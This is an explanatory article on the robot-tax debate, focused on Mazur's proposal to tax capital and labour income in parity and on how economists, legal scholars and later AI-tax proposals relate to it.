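Costinot and Werning took the wage effects of robots from Acemoglu and Restrepo's US data. Total earnings were 245 times total spending on robots. They assumed that a 1% rise in pay leads people to work 0.5% more, and calculated a tax of 4.28% of a robot's price, or 3.78% to 6.42% under other assumptions. Their 2018 draft had given 1% to 3.7%, which MIT's news office still reported in December 2022.

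Even the higher figures are far below what Gates seemed to have in mind. A 4.28% tax on a $250,000 machine is a single payment of $10,700, while the federal taxes on the $50,000 worker in his example come to about $66,500 over five years. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

Two results support Shiller's idea of a temporary tax. In a simplified version of their model, Costinot and Werning found that the best tax rate falls as robots become cheaper and more common, even while inequality grows. This is partly because relative wages respond less to each further change. In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) found that governments should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working, and that the best rate is zero once those workers have retired.

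Costinot and Werning's estimate omits the harm to communities that concerned Shiller, which would justify a higher tax, and the spillovers that Atkinson described, which would justify a lower tax or a subsidy. It also relies on wage data that end in 2007.

A robot tax need not reduce output. Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, modelled an economy in which people save only out of their wages. Automation lowers wages, so people save less and firms have less money to invest. A robot tax can then raise both output per person and welfare in the long run, although it cannot start lasting growth. These results depend heavily on the assumption about saving. In models where a single typical household also saves out of its capital income, automation can sustain growth by itself.

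The effect also depends on what the government taxes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which competing firms automate too much and a tax on profits does not stop them. If a firm would make $110 in profit by automating and $100 by keeping its workers, a 25% tax leaves it $82.50 if it automates and $75 if it doesn't, so it still automates. A $15 charge for automating would make keeping the workers more profitable. Gates had suggested taking part of the money from the profits that labour-saving machines generate. In this model, taxing those profits would raise revenue without slowing automation.

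## Mazur's alternative and how it has been received

Mazur wanted governments to raise more money from capital as a whole without singling out robots. She was presenting the idea within months of Gates's interview. Her CV lists a talk called "Taxing the Robots" at a workshop in Toronto in June 2017, two years before the article came out.

### The argument of "Taxing the Robots"

Mazur (2019), in *Taxing the Robots*, accepted that the worries behind a robot tax might be valid. Robots and AI were outperforming people in jobs that had seemed safe, which could put people out of work, widen inequality and reduce public revenue. She disagreed with the tax's supporters about the remedy because she thought the tax system was the problem and robots only made it worse.

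Mazur argued that "the tax law currently undertaxes capital income and overtaxes labor income", a line Hemel quotes from her article. Tax breaks for equipment lead firms to buy too much of it, and she expected "an overinvestment in automation". The result is deadweight loss, or value that nobody receives because a tax has changed people's choices. In Abbott and Bogenschneider's example of the $50,000 robot, the deadweight loss is the extra $5,000 in resources that the robot uses.

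She described a robot tax as "essentially a tax on the capital employed by the business" that uses the robot. It would therefore do part of what she wanted, but owners of assets other than robots would keep their advantages. She also warned that it could limit innovation.

A narrow tax would also raise little revenue. At Costinot and Werning's rate of 4.28%, a robot tax would bring in about $9 for every $50,000 of US wages, while the payroll tax brings in $7,650. Taxing software too would raise more, but it would require the broad definition that makes the tax hard to draft.

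Mazur proposed instead to tax capital income and labour income "in parity". Hemel summarises her tax measures as a broader payroll tax base and higher taxes on capital income. Mazur did not think tax policy could solve everything, so she also proposed other measures to improve the labour market, support displaced workers and encourage innovation.

### What parity would require

Parity is harder to define than it sounds, because the top US tax rates on wages and corporate profit are already close. By Hemel's figures, the highest federal rate on an extra dollar of wages was 40.22%. A company that earned an extra $100 in profit owed $21 in corporate tax. If it paid the other $79 to a rich shareholder as a dividend, the shareholder owed 23.8% of that, or $18.80. The two taxes together came to $39.80.

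But much capital income escapes the second tax. Hemel cites an estimate that taxable accounts held less than a quarter of US corporate stock in 2015. Owners of shares that pay no dividends can also keep them until death, and their heirs can then sell them without paying tax on the gain made during the owner's lifetime. Expensing weakens the first tax. A government that wanted parity would probably come closer to it by closing these gaps than by raising the top rates.

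### Payroll tax and help for workers

In November 2022, Mazur discussed her options for changing the payroll tax in *I, Taxpayer*, the second half of a two-part Tax Notes podcast. Abbott had argued for a robot tax in the first half. Mazur's most drastic option was to replace the payroll tax with something less dependent on wages, which she considered politically unfeasible. Congress could also exempt employers from their half of the tax, exempt the first portion of everyone's wages, or offer a refundable wage credit, which workers would receive even if they owed no income tax.

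Dropping the employer's half of the payroll tax on a $50,000 wage would cost the government $3,825 a year, and exempting the first $10,000 from both halves would cost $1,530. Mazur conceded that each change would take money from Social Security and Medicare. She argued that the government would need a new source of revenue even if it left the payroll tax alone.

All these options reduce the tax on wages, whereas the article proposed broadening the payroll tax base. The government could do both by extending the tax to other kinds of income and using the proceeds to cut the rate on wages.

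Mazur said that the employer's half of the payroll tax may lead firms to use robots even when this is inefficient. But if workers bear the whole tax, as in the standard view that Hemel cited, abolishing the employer's half would eventually raise their pay without slowing automation.

Hemel was also less worried about the funding of Social Security. If automation moves income from low-paid to high-paid workers, payroll tax revenue may fall while income tax revenue rises. Congress could then cover the shortfall from the general budget, so he considered it little more than "an intragovernmental accounting issue". That solution depends on total revenue not falling, and Mazur expected it to fall.

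For workers, Mazur suggested larger education grants, cheaper student loans and tax incentives for employers that hire and train people. She also wanted stronger support for those who lose their jobs, such as higher unemployment benefits and wage insurance. Shiller had also wanted wage insurance, but with a robot tax to help pay for it. Mazur listed universal basic income as an option and noted that it is controversial and extremely expensive.

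Mazur's alternative does not depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. She cited one estimate that automation could displace 47% of US jobs, but also cited evidence that the most automated countries mostly have low unemployment. She said nobody could know who was right, but everyone expected at least serious disruption in the short term.

### Would taxing all capital slow automation too?

If a tax on robots slows their adoption, a tax on all capital might do the same. The answer depends largely on what happens to the deductions. Suppose a firm uses its own money to buy a machine for $100,000, and the machine brings in $110,000 a year later and is then worn out. The firm's yearly return after corporate tax is:

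| When the firm deducts the cost | At a 21% tax rate | At a 35% tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| At once (expensing) | 10% | 10% |
| A year later, when the money comes in | 7.9% | 6.5% |

At a 35% rate with expensing, the firm saves $35,000 in tax when it buys the machine, so it puts in $65,000 of its own money. A year later it keeps $71,500 of the $110,000, again a 10% return. The government in effect pays 35% of the cost and takes 35% of the proceeds.

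A higher corporate rate alone would therefore do little to slow automation while expensing lasts, and it would leave in place the advantage that Mazur criticized. Slower deductions would reduce that advantage, but firms would then buy fewer machines. That is partly desirable if, as she thinks, firms now buy too many.

In *The Robot Tax Debate Heats Up*, a Wall Street Journal article, Rubin (2020) reported that Mazur preferred higher taxes on corporations and investment income in general. "I just haven't seen a workable robot tax solution," she told him. She thought the broader taxes would raise money from companies that profit from automation without directly deterring innovation or encouraging firms to move abroad.

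One plan at the time came from Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, who proposed it during his short presidential campaign. Companies would pay five years' worth of payroll tax for every job they automated, which could be up to $38,250 for a $50,000 job. The government would have to decide which jobs a firm had automated.

Mazur has good reason to prefer a broad tax to a robot tax. A broad tax gives a firm no reason to choose other equipment over a robot, and it can raise the same sum at a lower rate. Her point about firms moving abroad is weaker, because ordinary corporate taxes also affect where companies invest.

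In the Tax Notes interview, she answered this by supporting international coordination through the "two-pillar" plan, which more than 130 countries had agreed on in 2021. The first pillar would let countries tax part of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from local customers, even if the companies have no office there. The second sets a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. The first pillar has not taken effect, and in January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from the main rules of the second. A country that raises its taxes on capital today therefore has less protection against relocation than Mazur hoped for.

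She also said in the interview that it is "never a good idea to penalize technological progress" and that governments should invest in robots. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that firms already automate too much. A government could pay for research into robots while ending the tax breaks for buying them, but she did not make that distinction.

### Mazur between the two camps

Mazur accepts some version of the three arguments that Atkinson rebutted, on revenue, inequality and neutrality, but still opposes a robot tax. Her position shares something with each side:

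| | Does the tax system encourage automation? | Should automation itself be taxed? | Should capital pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott and Bogenschneider | Yes, and it should be neutral | Yes, as one option | Yes, as one option |
| Mazur | Yes, and too much | No | Yes |
| Atkinson | Yes, and rightly | No | No, equipment deserves tax breaks |
| Hemel | Probably not | No | Perhaps, for other reasons |

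Two of Abbott and Bogenschneider's five measures, a higher corporate tax rate and tax relief for employing people, overlap with Mazur's. The tax relief could include abolishing the employer's half of the payroll tax. Mazur disagrees with them mainly about taxes that depend on how much a firm has automated. She objects that a government often cannot tell how many workers a robot has displaced, or whether the robot has helped workers instead.

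Abbott debated robot taxes with Ryan Avent, an economics columnist at The Economist. They took opposing sides, but Somers reported in *The case for taxing robots — or not* that both wanted to shift taxes from labour to capital. Abbott described a robot tax as a way of saying that "we need to tax capital more than we're taxing labor". He also suggested higher taxes on very profitable companies that rely heavily on automation.

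Avent opposed a robot tax. He pointed out that most robots work in manufacturing while most people work in services, and that Japan, Germany and South Korea had record employment despite their many robots. He thought it would be a shame to restrain technology out of doubt that society could adapt to it. The audience at the MIT Media Lab gave him more votes than it gave Abbott. Both speakers wanted capital to carry more of the burden, so the audience was not voting on that part of Mazur's case.

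### Citations and engagement

Several scholars cite Mazur's article only in passing. Bogenschneider lists it in his opening footnote with other work on automation and tax. Kisska-Schulze and Davis-Nozemack (2020), in *Humans vs. Robots*, describe it in one line of a footnote as a proposal for "balancing capital and labor income". Yet their own argument resembles hers. They think the call for a robot tax hides a conflict that a new levy would not resolve, between tax policies that promote innovation and the payroll taxes that fund social insurance.

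Hemel engaged with the article more closely. He referred readers to Mazur's "comprehensive and thoughtful critique of a robot tax", and she had commented on his essay. But he rejected her premise that the tax system favours capital, because he thought this was true only if one takes an income tax as the standard.

His objection weakens her reasons more than her proposals, because he saw other grounds for taxing capital. A tax on wages alone misses the gains that company founders take in shares. A tax on capital income also reaches people who owe their wealth to rich parents. He added that someone who would ideally tax only consumption could still support a higher tax on capital gains while that ideal isn't achievable.

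Hemel also questioned whether workers displaced by automation deserve special help. Employment in the US formal wear rental industry fell by 46.9% between 2007 and 2016, partly because fewer people were marrying. He saw no reason to treat someone who lost a job there worse than a port worker replaced by a machine. Some of Mazur's measures, such as higher unemployment benefits, would help both workers.

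Other scholars also opposed a robot tax but differed on what to do instead. Soled and Thomas came closest to Mazur's remedy in *Automation and the Income Tax* (2018), arguing that all income should bear a similar tax burden whatever its source. They thanked her for her help with the article. Kisska-Schulze and Mock were nearer to Atkinson in *The Robotic Revolution* (2021), arguing that the law cannot define a robot and that US tax policy should encourage robotics. Kovacev saw many pitfalls in robot tax laws but thought the debate was useful for working out how tax systems should respond to AI.

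De la Feria and Grau Ruiz (2022), in *Taxing Robots*, agreed with Mazur that a robot tax is in effect an extra tax on capital. They argued that the idea is popular because people judge each tax separately, so when income tax revenue is at risk, people look for a substitute for that tax and overlook the rest of the system. People also prefer taxes that someone else pays, as a robot tax seems to be. The two quoted a saying attributed to Senator Russell Long, "Don't tax you. Don't tax me. Tax that fellow behind the tree!" This may explain the tax's popularity, but a tax can be popular for bad reasons and still be worth having, so their case against it rests on the economic and legal objections.

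### From robots to AI

Mazur's argument covered AI from the start, and in the Tax Notes interview she counted software and algorithms as robots. She thought they made a robot tax harder to administer, because software has no obvious location. If a French firm uses an American company's AI on servers in Ireland, three countries might claim the tax, or none. Owners could also move the software abroad to avoid the tax. She also suggested that smarter robots might devise new ways to avoid tax.

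She returned to the subject on 19 January 2026 in Cross Border Tax Radio's *Taxation of Robots*. The interview covered how robots differ from AI, whether tax law can define them, and how a country should tax the profits that foreign businesses earn there through robots' digital presence. Mazur has also written a chapter, "Policy Options to Address the 'Robot Threat'", for a 2026 book on the taxation of data and AI.

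Politicians and companies have proposed taxes closer to Abbott's approach. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large corporations, with the money going to workers harmed by AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes a similar charge, which firms pay for replacing workers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" in May 2025, under which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. The tax fits neither route well. It doesn't require anyone to work out whose job a machine has taken, but it falls equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors and a firm that uses it to replace its clerks. It also singles out one technology, an approach Mazur opposes.

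The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed that generative AI companies pay a tax in their own shares instead of cash, which would make the public a part owner of the companies. Like Mazur, they want to collect more from the owners of capital, and their tax does not depend on layoffs. But it applies to one industry, whereas she would treat all capital alike. Varoufakis's public trust, which would hold shares in companies generally, is closer to her principle.

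Supporters of AI taxes often start from Mazur's diagnosis even when they propose a different remedy. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel calls the claim that the tax code overtaxes labour and undertaxes capital "the popular narrative" behind these taxes. He questions that claim and doubts that the taxes would raise enough. One optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year, and Michel notes that even a 100% tax on all of it would not cover the federal deficit. This is a strong objection to using AI taxes to fund new benefits for everyone, but it hardly applies to Mazur's proposal, which would draw on capital income from the whole economy.

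The Cato Institute (2026) raises a more serious problem for her. It argues that owners pass capital taxes on to workers, because the taxes reduce investment, which slows productivity growth and holds down wages. The easier it becomes to move capital abroad, the stronger this effect should be. How much workers lose is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear about a quarter of the corporate tax. On that assumption, a shift from payroll tax to corporate tax would still benefit workers as a group, though by less than the cut in payroll tax suggests.

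In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. This is closer to Hemel's thinking than to Mazur's or Abbott's. People who live on profits from AI would pay the tax when they spend the money. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to stop working if AI systems themselves use a growing share of the economy's resources, because human spending would then be too small a base. At that stage they would tax the AI systems directly.
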